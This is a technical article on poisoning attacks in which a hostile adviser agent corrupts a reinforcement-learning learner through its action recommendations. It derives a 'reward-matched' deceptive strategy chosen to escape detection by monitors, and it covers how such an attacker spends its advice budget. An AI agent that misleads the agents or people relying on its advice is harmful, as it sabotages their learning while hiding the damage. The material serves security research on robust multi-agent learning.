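# Poisoning attacks on action advising in multi-agent reinforcement learning

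## Reinforcement learning and advice between agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring more reward in the long run. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared environment. Trial and error is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to let agents help one another. One of the simplest is action advising, in which one agent tells another during training which action to take in its current state. The agent that asks for or receives advice is the learner (also called the "student" or "advisee"), and the agent that gives it is the adviser (or "teacher"). A poisoning attack on action advising uses this advice to corrupt what the learner learns during training.

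### States, rewards and Q-values

At each step of a reinforcement-learning task, the agent observes a state *s*, a description of its situation such as the contents of the cells around a robot. It picks an action *a*, receives an immediate reward *r(s,a)*, and moves to a new state *s′*. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

The agent's aim is the largest return, which is the sum of the rewards over time with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

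$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.8, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 8 if it comes one step later, and about 1.1 if it comes ten steps later.

The Q-value *Q(s,a)* is the expected return of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting by a given policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy has nothing more to learn, since it can pick the action with the highest value in every state. Learning therefore means improving the estimates. In a small task the agent keeps them in a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action. The algorithm known as Q-learning changes one entry after each step:

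$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. The new evidence, in the large brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

*Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses a search-and-rescue grid as a test. A robot earns 10 for finding a victim, −5 for hitting an obstacle and 0 for an ordinary move, with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.8. Suppose the robot's table gives moving right a value of 2. The robot moves right, receives 0, and arrives beside a victim, where the best action has a value of 10. The new entry is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (0 + 0.8 × 10) = 3.2. If the robot had instead moved up, also with a starting value of 2 and a reward of 0, into a dead end where the best action has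 a value of 1, the entry for moving up would become 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (0 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.76.

Both moves gave the same reward, so the two updates differed only because the estimates for the next states differed. Early in training, those estimates are still at their starting values, and the two updates would be identical. The robot can tell the good move from the poor one only after it has learned something about where each leads.

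An agent that always took the action with the highest current Q-value might never discover that another action was better. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), which set the pattern for later work on advising, used ε = 0.05.

Algorithms differ in how they treat such detours. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that its update assumes the agent will take the best action next, even if it takes another. An on-policy algorithm such as Sarsa uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next. If the robot beside the victim then makes a random move into an obstacle, an action with a value of −5, Q-learning still raises the earlier entry to 3.2, while Sarsa lowers it to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.8 × (−5) = 0.8.

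This matters for advice because an advised action is also one that the learner's own policy did not choose. Torrey and Taylor had their learners treat advice as "a particularly lucky form of exploration", which required almost no change to the algorithms. Sarsa learners gained more from advice than Q-learners did, which Torrey and Taylor thought was probably because Sarsa takes exploration more into account.

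Large tasks have too many states for a table of Q-values, so a deep Q-network estimates the values with a neural network instead. It also keeps a replay memory of past steps and trains on random samples from it, so it can reuse a single advised step in many later updates. When several agents share an environment, the next state and the rewards depend on what all of them do, so the task changes for each agent as the others learn.

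### One exchange of advice

Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the exchange between two agents in a form that fits most of the field:

1. The learner observes its state, and its policy proposes an action.
2. The learner decides whether to ask for advice. (In other designs the adviser watches and decides whether to offer it.)
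3. The adviser considers the learner's state and its own Q-values for that state, then replies with an action or declines.
4. The learner carries out the advised action in place of the one it had intended.
5. The environment returns a reward and a new state, and the learner updates its estimates as it would after any other step.

The adviser influences which experiences the learner collects, and therefore which entries it updates, but does not change the reward in step 5. In most early designs, the learner follows all the advice it receives. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) state explicitly in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the learner always does so.

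Designs differ in who starts the exchange. In Torrey and Taylor's version, the adviser follows the learner through every state and decides when to give advice. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, object that this demands constant communication and attention from an adviser that cannot see what the learner already knows, so they let the learner ask for advice. Their learner judges how unfamiliar a state is only against states where it has already received advice, so if it learns a mediocre policy alone while the adviser is absent, it will still ask once the adviser appears. Amir and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, proposed a third design in which both sides must agree to the exchange, to reduce the attention that a human adviser would have to give.

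### The advice budget

Nearly all of these methods cap the amount of advice. Torrey and Taylor introduced the cap, now known as the advice budget, because people have limited patience, some domains limit communication, and too much advice could hinder a learner that differs greatly from its adviser. Their adviser has already learned a good policy, which stays fixed, and can recommend an action at most *n* times. They compared four rules for choosing when to give this advice.

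Early advising uses them up in the first *n* states. Importance advising saves them for states where the choice of action matters, which the adviser measures from its own Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If every action leads to the same return, the state's importance *I(s)* is zero and advice would be wasted. In mistake correcting, the learner announces its intended action, and the adviser intervenes only if the state is important and the action is wrong. Predictive advising replaces the announcement with a classifier that predicts the learner's next action from its past behaviour.

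The main test was the arcade game Pac-Man. The budget was 1,000 recommendations, about half the steps in one well-played game, and the learners trained for 1,000 games. Mistake correcting consistently beat importance advising, which had a slight but consistent edge over early advising. Torrey and Taylor compared whole learning curves and gave no single speed-up figure, but the curves show that advice on a very small share of well-chosen steps changed how fast an agent learned. *I(s)* also marks the states where a wrong recommendation would do the most harm, though they tested only sincere advisers.

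Torrey and Taylor started the learner's Q-values low so that it would benefit much more from advice. With low starting values, an advised action that earns an immediate reward stands out. If the values start too high, the learner keeps trying untested actions and puts off repeating the advised ones.

An expert adviser can still give unsuitable advice. Fachantidis and colleagues point out that an adviser's Q-value for an action is correct only if the learner then follows the adviser's policy. A beginner who takes one recommendation and then returns to its own habits may end up in a position that only an expert could exploit. However, none of the advisers in Torrey and Taylor's experiments harmed a learner, and some learners with a better representation of the game overtook advisers that had helped them.

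### Advice among agents that are all still learning

Agents that all learn from scratch have no expert to consult. In *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), da Silva, Glatt and Costa argued that they can still help each other, because at any moment one agent may have explored a region that another has just entered. Each agent in their framework can both ask for and give advice, with a separate budget for each.

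A learner that needs help broadcasts its state to every agent within reach. Each recipient decides whether it knows enough to answer. If several reply, the learner takes the action that the majority advise. This is a simple aggregation rule, a formula for combining the advice of several advisers. If nobody replies, the learner explores as usual.

The importance measure *I(s)* works badly here, since the Q-values of a half-trained agent swing about. da Silva and colleagues therefore tied confidence to experience. An agent that has visited a state *n(s)* times asks for advice there with probability

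$$P_{\text{ask}}(s) = (1+\upsilon)^{-\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where υ is a scaling constant, 0.5 in their experiments. In a state it has never seen, the agent is certain to ask. After 4 visits the probability is 44%, and after 16 it is 20%. The probability of answering a request runs the other way and rises with the adviser's own visits. In the more successful of their two variants, it also depends on how far apart the adviser's Q-values are.

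They tested this on simulated robot football, with three attackers learning from scratch against a skilled goalkeeper. Over 5,000 training episodes and 50 repetitions, that variant scored significantly more often than learning without advice from about episode 1,400 to the end, and it used less than 40% of its budget. Torrey and Taylor's importance rule, applied to these novices, made them significantly worse than no advice at all between roughly episodes 100 and 750. When the learners also announced their intended actions, the budget lasted longer, but so did the damage, and final performance was lower. None of the agents was malicious, so the harm came from misplaced confidence alone.

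Visit counts fail in large tasks where the same state rarely recurs. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaced them with a neural network's prediction error, which shrinks as states become familiar. This extended peer advising to deep reinforcement learning.

### Forms of advice

A recommended action is the most portable kind of advice because the two agents only need to share a set of actions. *A Study on Learning Knowledge-based Security in Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, 2024) lists richer kinds. An adviser can send the Q-value of one action or its Q-values for all the actions in a state. Agents built on neural networks can also exchange recorded training data or network parameters.

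In value advice, the adviser sends Q-value estimates for all actions instead of recommending one, so the learner makes the final choice. Ye and colleagues used value advice in a method they call differential advising. Earlier methods let an adviser help only if it had been in exactly the learner's state, which rarely happens when a state has many components. Differential advising also accepts advice based on a neighbouring state, one that differs from the learner's by at most 1 in total across all components. For a robot that observes the eight cells around it, one cell may differ.

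The learner first adds random noise to each Q-value it receives. This technique comes from differential privacy, where noise hides the effect of any single record on a query's answer. The learner then raises the probability of actions whose noisy value is above average and lowers the probability of the others. Value advice used this way changes the learner's policy before the environment returns any reward, whereas a recommended action changes it only through the experience that follows.

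In their hardest test, three simulated factories balanced loads of six types of item. Differential advising converged after about 500 rounds of learning, compared with about 600 for da Silva and colleagues' action advice and about 900 for learning alone. The comparison does not isolate the value of sending Q-values, because differential advising also drew on more states. Ye and colleagues claim to prove that the added noise very probably raises an agent's average reward, but their proof does not support this. The noise is symmetric around zero, so it helps at most half the time, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

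### What advice gains, and where the field stands

The clearest early measurement of how advice affects learning comes from Omidshafiei and colleagues in 2018. Two agents had to reach opposite goals in a corridor of 17 cells or a room of 17 by 5. They measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when agents learn faster or end up performing better. Without advice, the area was 36 in the corridor and 22 in the room. With their method, in which agents learn when to ask for advice and what to advise, it was 71 and 79. The agents first needed a series of training sessions to learn to advise.

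More advice did not lead to better results. Early advising and another older rule that gave advice freely scored 0 in both games, even though the advisers had expert policies. In a simpler game, the researchers also tried rewarding advisers according to the reward their learners earned. The advisers dictated the best action every time, and rewards rose. But the learners performed poorly when tested alone afterwards, so high reward during training was not evidence that they had learned anything.

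Recent work has concentrated on getting more out of each piece of advice. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) noted that a learner in a noisy environment may not master an action it performs only once, and they let learners repeat old advice. Liang and Cruz (2026) extend this idea in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, with a single trained adviser and one learner. The learner stores every recommendation with a compressed record of the 16 most recent states. When no new advice arrives, it searches its memory for similar situations and may reuse the action that the closest matches agree on.

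On a pole-balancing task, a memory that required an exact match supplied advice 18 times on average, while the new memory supplied it about 28,000 times. Learning sped up in the early stages, although in one continuous control task the stored advice seemed to hold the learner back later on. Liang and Cruz also tested an adviser that was right 90% of the time and made random errors otherwise. Their method was as sensitive to these errors as its predecessors, because it finds relevant advice without checking its quality. They did not test deliberately harmful advice, which would pass through the same memory.

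Other researchers have used more informative advice. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner consults an expert when it is uncertain, and it learned faster still when the expert also named the state features that justified the action. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), the adviser rates how beneficial a state is likely to be, and the method makes the learner more or less likely to take actions that lead to it.

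### The assumption of friendly advisers

All of this early work assumed that advisers meant well. Torrey and Taylor remarked that correcting for errors, a major concern when humans teach machines, was not an important issue when the teachers were agents. da Silva and colleagues stated that their agents cooperate on a shared task and that self-interested agents would require trust mechanisms, which were outside the scope of the work. Such mechanisms would be needed because each adviser in their framework calculates its own confidence in private and the learner acts on any answer it gets, so a hostile agent could reply to every request.

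There were some precautions against bad advice. Before adopting the majority vote, da Silva and colleagues noted that its originators had meant it to soften the effect of poor advice and had also let a confident learner refuse advice. Those measures were aimed at mistaken advisers. In their 2020 review of the field, Ye and colleagues named one exception to the usual assumption that agents are benign and cooperative. It was an earlier paper of their own, in which malicious agents gave false advice to hurt the others' learning.

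## What the attack is and how an adviser plans it

The simplest hostile adviser gives false advice every time. *More Than Privacy* (2020), a review of uses for differential privacy in artificial intelligence, describes such an adviser among the neighbours that a learner asks what to do. Honest neighbours name the best action they know. The hostile one's consistency makes it easier to filter out, and the review suggests doing this with the exponential mechanism, a randomised rule that strongly favours higher-scoring options.

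A subtler adviser would recommend actions that look right when the learner tries them. The learner sees the immediate reward first, so the adviser can pick an action that gives the same immediate reward as the best action but leads to a worse state. The learner loses reward only later, when the loss is hard to trace back to the advice.

### Reward-matched advice

Let *a\** be the best action in state *s*, the one with the highest Q-value. The adviser first lists every action whose immediate reward equals that of *a\** or differs from it by no more than a tolerance ε:

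$$M_\varepsilon(s) = \{\,a : |r(s,a) - r(s,a^*)| \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

It then recommends the action on this list with the lowest Q-value:

$$a' = \arg\min_{a \in M_\varepsilon(s)} Q(s,a)$$

"Reward-matched advice" is a descriptive label for such recommendations, not a standard term. Where rewards are random, *r(s,a)* stands for the average.

The cost to the learner follows from the Bellman equation, which splits each Q-value into the reward received now and the discounted value of what comes next:

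$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$$

Here *V(s′)* is the value of the next state, meaning the highest Q-value available there. Subtracting the equation for *a′* from the equation for *a\** gives the loss:

$$Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a') = \bigl[r(s,a^*) - r(s,a')\bigr] + \gamma\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a^*] - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a']\bigr)$$

If the rewards match exactly, the term in square brackets is zero, and the loss is γ times the difference in expected next-state value. With a tolerance of ε, the term lies between −ε and ε. When it is negative, the bad action gives the learner slightly more immediate reward than the good one.

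If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of a state lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and the damage from a single matched recommendation is at most γ/(1−γ). This limit rises as the task gives more weight to distant rewards, from 9 when γ is 0.9 to 99 when γ is 0.99.

These results are arithmetic. They measure how much worse the recommended action is, and leave open how a learner's estimates respond to it.

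### A choice between two actions

Suppose a learner has two actions, and both give an immediate reward of 0. The good action leads to a reward of 10 one step later, and the bad action leads to a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, their Q-values are 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A learner that follows an adviser's recommendation to take the bad action loses 8.1 in discounted return, even though the immediate reward is the same.

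If the payoffs instead come ten steps after the choice, with no rewards in between, the Q-values fall to about 3.5 and 0.35, and the loss falls to about 3.1. A monitor that adds up the rewards over the next five steps gets 0 on both branches. It needs either a window as long as the delay or a good estimate of the intermediate states' values to detect the difference.

Delay therefore helps the adviser hide but reduces the discounted loss. The strength of this trade-off depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, the ten-step version still causes a loss of about 8.1, as much as the one-step version at γ = 0.9.

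The loss of 8.1 assumes that the learner would otherwise have chosen the good action. A beginner that picks between the two actions at random has an expected payoff of (9 + 0.9)/2 = 4.95, so the bad advice lowers its expected payoff by only 4.05. The loss also depends on what the learner does afterwards. If a learner on the good branch reaches the payoff of 10 only half the time and otherwise gets nothing, the good action is worth 4.5 to it and the loss falls to 3.6.

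Fachantidis and colleagues identified this difficulty for honest advisers, and it both hinders and helps a dishonest one. An adviser that plans with an expert's Q-values will overestimate the harm it does to this learner. But the adviser also has an innocent explanation for a poor result, because sound advice can turn out badly when a beginner cannot follow it up with good actions.

Matching the reward protects the adviser against a learner that has visited the state before, or against an observer that knows what reward a good action should earn. It would serve no purpose against a learner visiting the state for the first time, because the learner sees only the reward for the action it took and cannot tell that another action would have earned a higher one.

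Random rewards make a near match harder to detect. Suppose the reward for each action has a standard deviation of 1 and the bad action's reward is 0.1 lower on average. The learner would have to try each action about 800 times before the gap reached two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a difference as real.

### States where the attack fails

If no other action falls within the tolerance, *a\** is the only action on the list, and the adviser must give good advice, stay silent or accept a visible drop in reward. The search-and-rescue grid used by Ye and colleagues has some states with alternatives to *a\** and some without. An ordinary move earns 0, so in open ground the adviser can send the robot away from the victims without changing its immediate reward. Beside a single victim, only one move earns 10, so it is the only action on the list.

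The attack needs actions that have the same immediate reward but lead to different states. If two corridors give the same reward and lead to the same room, the adviser has nothing to exploit, because the next-state values are equal.

Games with occasional rewards offer many such choices. In the version of Pac-Man that Fachantidis and colleagues used, a small pellet is worth 10 points, a power pellet 50 and the first edible ghost 200. Neighbouring pellets are four moves apart, so most moves earn nothing in any direction, and the game ends when a ghost catches the player. An adviser could steer the player toward a ghost through a series of moves that earn 0 points. When an edible ghost worth 200 points is within reach, the adviser could not suggest a different move with the same reward unless another edible ghost was just as close.

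Tasks that give the same small penalty for every step are similarly vulnerable, since all moves that do not finish the task earn the same immediate reward. A task that rewards each step by its exact progress is harder to attack, because a move in the wrong direction immediately earns less. With a tight tolerance, the adviser could recommend only moves that are slightly worse.

The importance measure *I(s)*, the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state, overstates what a reward-matched adviser can do. The lowest-valued action may be a collision with an immediate penalty, which the matching rule excludes. The relevant quantity is the matched loss:

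$$L_\varepsilon(s) = Q(s,a^*) - \min_{a \in M_\varepsilon(s)} Q(s,a)$$

*L(s)* can never exceed *I(s)*. In a state with a cliff on one side and two safe-looking paths on the other, *I(s)* may be large while *L(s)* is close to zero.

### What the adviser sees, knows and controls

In action advising, it is important that both agents have the same goal, because the recommendations come directly from the adviser's own policy (*Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, 2021). A hostile adviser has a different goal, but the rest of the arrangement stays the same.

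When the learner starts the exchange, the adviser sees the learner's state each time it asks for help. When the adviser starts it, the adviser watches every state and may also see the learner's actions and rewards. The formal model by Fachantidis and colleagues lets the adviser see all three.

An adviser can learn about the learner from the request itself. Under the visit-count rule of da Silva and colleagues, for example, a learner that asks for help probably has little experience of its current state, and so has little to check the advice against.

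To match rewards, the adviser must know roughly what reward each action gives, and to choose the most harmful match it needs Q-values for bad actions as well as good ones. An expert that has learned the same task has much of this information. However, a Q-table stores only the combined value of each action, so the adviser would have to keep a separate record of average rewards. An expert also tends to have the least experience of bad actions, so the action with the lowest estimate will often be one that it has underrated, and will do less harm than planned.

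Liu and Lai (2023) distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A white-box attacker knows the whole environment. A gray-box attacker does not, but it already has a policy it wants the agents to adopt. A black-box attacker has only its own reward function to maximise. An expert adviser is close to a white-box attacker, while a peer that is still learning is closer to a black-box one.

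The adviser controls whether to give advice and what to recommend. The environment still returns the true reward and next state. The threat is greatest when the learner follows all advice, because each recommendation then determines the learner's action. If the learner can refuse advice, the adviser can only influence its actions.

An attacker can harm a learner using only messages. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker that could only attach messages to what a learner observed. It could not hide the true observation, change the rewards or the environment, see the learner's actions or read its parameters. The messages had no preset meaning, and the learner was not told to trust them. The attacker still significantly changed the learner's performance during and after training, in some cases by interfering with the function the learner used to estimate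 values. It could also train the learner to respond to messages that later controlled its behaviour. An adviser is in a stronger position than this attacker because the learner requests its advice and acts on it.

A 2022 tutorial from the research institute MPI-SWS distinguishes targeted attacks, which force the victim to adopt a particular policy, from non-targeted attacks, which only lower the value of whatever policy it learns. Reward-matched advice as defined above is non-targeted, because the attacker can use any sufficiently bad next state. A targeted version would recommend the target policy's action wherever that action also matches the best reward. In their multi-agent study, Liu and Lai note that an attacker could also aim to reduce one agent's rewards or increase the total reward of a group of allies.

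### How advice differs from altered rewards and actions

Most poisoning research assumes the attacker has a different kind of access. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists the common attack models as poisoning rewards or costs, actions, and the environment or its transitions. For example, *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) describes how an attacker might hide a user's click from a recommender system's learning agent or invent one, which would falsify the agent's reward.

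The two-action example shows how these attacks differ from advice. The last column shows what the learner experiences when it chooses the good action, which should lead to a payoff of 10.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the learner experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward poisoning | The reward that reaches the learner | A false payoff, such as 0 |
| Action poisoning | The action that the environment carries out | The bad branch's payoff of 1, credited to the good action |
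| Control of a peer | Another agent's behaviour | A payoff that may really be lower while the peer misbehaves |
| Poisoned advice | The recommendation | The true payoff of 10 |

A reward attacker can reverse the learner's preference directly by reporting the 10 as a 0, which makes the good action appear to be worth 0 and the bad one 0.9. Reward-matched advice does not falsify any rewards.

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) describes an attacker that sits between the agent and the environment. The agent chooses one action, the attacker substitutes another, and the agent credits the outcome to its original choice. If the attacker always replaces the good action with the bad one, the two look equally good, each worth 0.9. To make the bad action look better, the attacker needs a third action that is worse than the bad one.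 If that third action has a payoff of 0, substituting it for the good action makes the good action appear worthless.

Liu and Lai built their main white-box attack on this principle. The attack changes nothing when the agent chooses the target action, which is the one the attacker wants. Otherwise, with probability α, it substitutes the worst action available under the target policy, and the rest of the time the target action. The target policy then looks optimal to the agent. The method works only if the target policy is better than the worst alternative in every state, because the attacker needs a worse action to substitute.

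They proved a limit on how often the attacker has to intervene. The expected number of substitutions is at most

$$\frac{\mathcal{R}(T)}{\alpha\,\Delta_{\min}}$$

where *R(T)* bounds the agent's regret over *T* steps, meaning the total reward it gives up while learning, and Δ_min is the smallest gap between the target policy's value and the worst alternative. If the agent learns efficiently, its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the attacker has to intervene on a shrinking share of them. The agent's own efficiency drives it toward the attacker's policy. A black-box version estimates the necessary values from the agent's experience, and it needed only a logarithmically growing number of substitutions against one well-known form of Q-learning.

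This guarantee does not apply to advice. An advised learner knows which action it took and credits the result correctly, so the adviser can only reduce how often the learner tries the good action, not make that action look bad. Once the budget runs out, a learner that keeps exploring will gather accurate evidence about the good action.

The tutorial draws a comparison with behaviour cloning, in which an agent copies recorded actions. An attacker can poison such an agent by writing the desired action into every record. Most reinforcement-learning agents do not copy actions in this way. A learner that accepts all advice takes whatever action it is given, as a behaviour-cloning agent does, but it still updates its estimates from the results.

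Attackers with direct access have limits too. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rangi, Xu and colleagues studied an attacker that must keep rewards between 0 and 1 and may intervene only when the agent departs from the target policy. They showed that this attacker cannot succeed in some tasks by changing only rewards, or in some tasks by changing only actions, but can succeed by changing both.

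For example, suppose the target action gives a reward of 0.2 and ends the task, while the alternative gives 0.9 and leads to a state where the target policy earns 1. The attacker can lower the 0.9 to 0 but isn't allowed to change the later reward of 1, so the alternative still looks better. If it instead replaces the alternative with the target action, both choices give 0.2. To make the alternative look worse, the attacker must both replace the action and report its reward as 0. Liu and Lai found something similar for several agents learning together. In some games, neither action nor reward manipulation alone is efficient and successful, even with full knowledge of the environment, but a mixed attack is.

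### Deciding when to spend the budget

An adviser with a limited number of recommendations has to choose the states in which to give false advice. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two common limits on attackers, the number of samples they may alter and the size of each alteration. The advice budget is a limit of the first kind. The reward tolerance ε resembles the second, but it limits the visible effect of a recommendation rather than the size of a change to the data.

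Fachantidis and colleagues posed the choice as a reinforcement-learning problem for an honest adviser. The adviser observes its remaining budget and what it can about the learner. On each step it either recommends an action or does nothing, and when the budget reaches zero it can only do nothing. Its reward can differ from the learner's and might, for instance, reflect how quickly the learner improves over many games. Fachantidis and colleagues assumed that both agents had the same goal in the task, but an attacker could keep the same structure and reward itself for the learner's failures.

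For a reward-matched adviser, let *W(x,b)* be the learner's expected return when the adviser has *b* recommendations left and uses them as harmfully as possible. The situation *x* includes the learner's state *s* and whatever else affects its future behaviour. If the learner obeys, then

$$W(x,b) = \min\Bigl\{\,\mathbb{E}[r + \gamma W(x',b) \mid \text{silence}],\ \min_{a \in M_\varepsilon(s)} \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma W(x',b-1) \mid a]\,\Bigr\}$$

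The first term is the result if the adviser stays silent and keeps the recommendation, and the second is the result if it uses the recommendation on the worst matched action. When the budget is zero, only the first term remains.

If the learner would have chosen *a\** anyway and the match is exact, the immediate reward *r* is the same in both terms. An adviser that looks only one step ahead then has no reason to prefer a harmful recommendation to silence, so the adviser must estimate long-run values to attack.

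Suppose the adviser has one recommendation left and must decide whether to use it now or save it. A lie in the learner's current state would lower the learner's expected return by 3.1, and the learner may soon reach a state where a lie would lower it by 8.1. Without discounting between the two states, the adviser should wait if the chance of reaching the second state is above 3.1/8.1, or about 38%. Otherwise, it should use the recommendation now.

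Simple rules could approximate this plan. A hostile adviser could adapt importance advising by comparing the matched loss *L(s)*, instead of *I(s)*, with the fixed threshold that *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. It should also reverse mistake correcting by discounting states where the learner is already likely to choose badly, since a recommendation there would change little.

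When the adviser can mislead the learner repeatedly, the losses add up along the route the learner takes. The total shortfall from the best possible return is the expected sum of the losses at each step, with a loss *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power *t*. An early lie can therefore reduce the return by more than its own loss if it leads to states with more harmful matches.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the most general treatment of attack planning relevant to this problem. Its attacker can alter the environment's state or the victim's observation, action or reward, but the paper does not include advice. For each of these, the attacker has a set of feasible manipulations, which are the changes it can make without raising suspicion. The paper shows that when the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary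 decision problem. The states of this problem record the interaction so far within the current step, the actions are the feasible manipulations, and the reward can be the negative of the victim's. Standard planning methods can find the best attack in polynomial time, so the computation grows at a manageable rate with the size of the task.

Advice to an obedient learner is a restricted action attack in this scheme, because the recommendation determines the action the environment receives and *M(s)* is the feasible set. Adding the remaining budget to the state multiplies the number of states by at most *b* + 1, which keeps the problem manageable. Treating advice this way accounts for the harm done while the advice lasts. It leaves out how the learner credits results to the action it took, which matters only once the policy can change.

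An experiment by McMahan and colleagues illustrates how much damage the reward match can rule out. The victim had 20 steps to cross a 10-by-10 grid. It earned 1 for each step spent at the goal, including the step of arrival, and lost 20 each time it entered a lava cell. Its best policy earned 3. The attacker could intervene only in two unguarded corner regions, yet an optimal action attack reduced the total to −160 by forcing the victim into lava. A reward-matched adviser could not recommend those moves, because entering lava gives an immediate reward of −20 when a safe move gives 0. If it could advise on every step in the same regions, it could still keep the victim from reaching the goal, for a total of 0. In this example, matching rewards to stay inconspicuous would reduce the damage from 163 to 3.

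McMahan and colleagues assume that the victim's policy is fixed, which is the main gap between their model and an attack during training. A learner changes with experience, so a complete plan has to track its estimates as well as its position. Fachantidis and colleagues noted the same obstacle in honest teaching, where the adviser faces a learner whose action probabilities change during training. McMahan and colleagues can handle a victim whose policy depends on a limited stretch of its past, but this makes the planning problem larger. A learner's policy can depend on everything it has experienced, and the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable.

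An attacker that knows the learner's current estimates can succeed much faster. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared reward attackers that adjusted to the learner's internal state with attackers that did not. When the limits on the attacker were loose, an adaptive attack could force a chosen policy in polynomial time, while a naive non-adaptive one needed exponential time. When the limits were tight enough, the learner provably learned the correct policy anyway. The experiments used deep reinforcement learning to find efficient attacks. An adviser would probably also benefit from knowing the learner's estimates, but it usually has to infer them from the learner's requests and behaviour, and it has less influence than an attacker that can rewrite rewards.

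### Poisoned teachers and poisoned peers

In *Poisoning Attack for Inter-agent Transfer Learning*, Cheng and Li (2021) studied a malicious adviser directly. They observed that most earlier work had ignored whether instructions were reliable. In their setting, one learner queries one teacher, which returns action advice for the current state. They formulated the poisoning attack as an optimization problem and found that an attacker that solves it can significantly influence the learner's performance under three query models. How much influence the attacker would keep if its advice had to match the best action's reward is a separate question.

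An attacker can also mislead a learner by changing how a peer agent behaves. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) studied a learner that shares an environment with a peer controlled by the attacker. The learner's rewards and next states depend on both agents' actions, so the attacker can change the learner's task through the peer's behaviour, without directly altering the learner's rewards, observations or actions.

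Suppose the payoff of 10 in the earlier example lies behind a door that a peer normally holds open. If the attacker keeps the peer away during training, the good branch pays nothing, and the learner is right to prefer the payoff of 1. That preference becomes a mistake only when the peer returns to its usual behaviour. Poisoned advice, by contrast, leaves the good branch open throughout.

Mohammadi and colleagues assumed that the peer had a default policy and measured the size of an attack by how far it moved the peer from that policy. They sought the smallest change that would make a chosen target policy the learner's best response. To allow for imperfect learning, they required every policy that was nearly optimal for the learner to agree with the target in the states that it would visit.

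Such a change does not always exist. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether it does is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The problem is hard because the peer's policy affects both the rewards the learner receives in each state and how often the learner reaches that state. By contrast, an attacker that can alter rewards without limit can always force the target policy. They also developed two practical methods for finding attacks. One searches gradually through policies in a known environment, and the other trains neural-network policies without a model of the environment. In their experiments, both found effective attacks.

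The hardness result does not transfer to reward-matched advice, because an adviser who knows the rewards and Q-values for a state can find the worst matched action by checking each action once. The hard part is predicting how the learner will change over a long series of recommendations. Detection also differs between the two attacks. In the attack by Mohammadi and colleagues, an observer who knows how the peer usually behaves might notice a departure from that behaviour, so they kept the departure small. To catch a reward-matched adviser in the same way, the observer would have to know what an honest adviser would have recommended in each state.

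## How following bad recommendations changes what an agent learns

A learner that always follows bad advice still records true rewards, but from a skewed sample of actions. It doesn't update its value estimates for actions the adviser never recommends.

Q-learning is off-policy, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a Q-learner can learn about the best policy even while behaving entirely at random. Random behaviour eventually visits every state-action pair, and the agent must visit a pair to update it, as *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. A hostile adviser can steer the agent away from the pairs that matter, so being off-policy may not protect it from bad advice.

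### Two advised episodes, step by step

In the earlier example, both actions give an immediate reward of 0, the good one leads to a later reward of 10 and the bad one to a later reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. Suppose every Q-value starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The learner breaks ties at random and updates the start state's Q-values before the next state's. An adviser recommends the bad action for two episodes and then stops advising.

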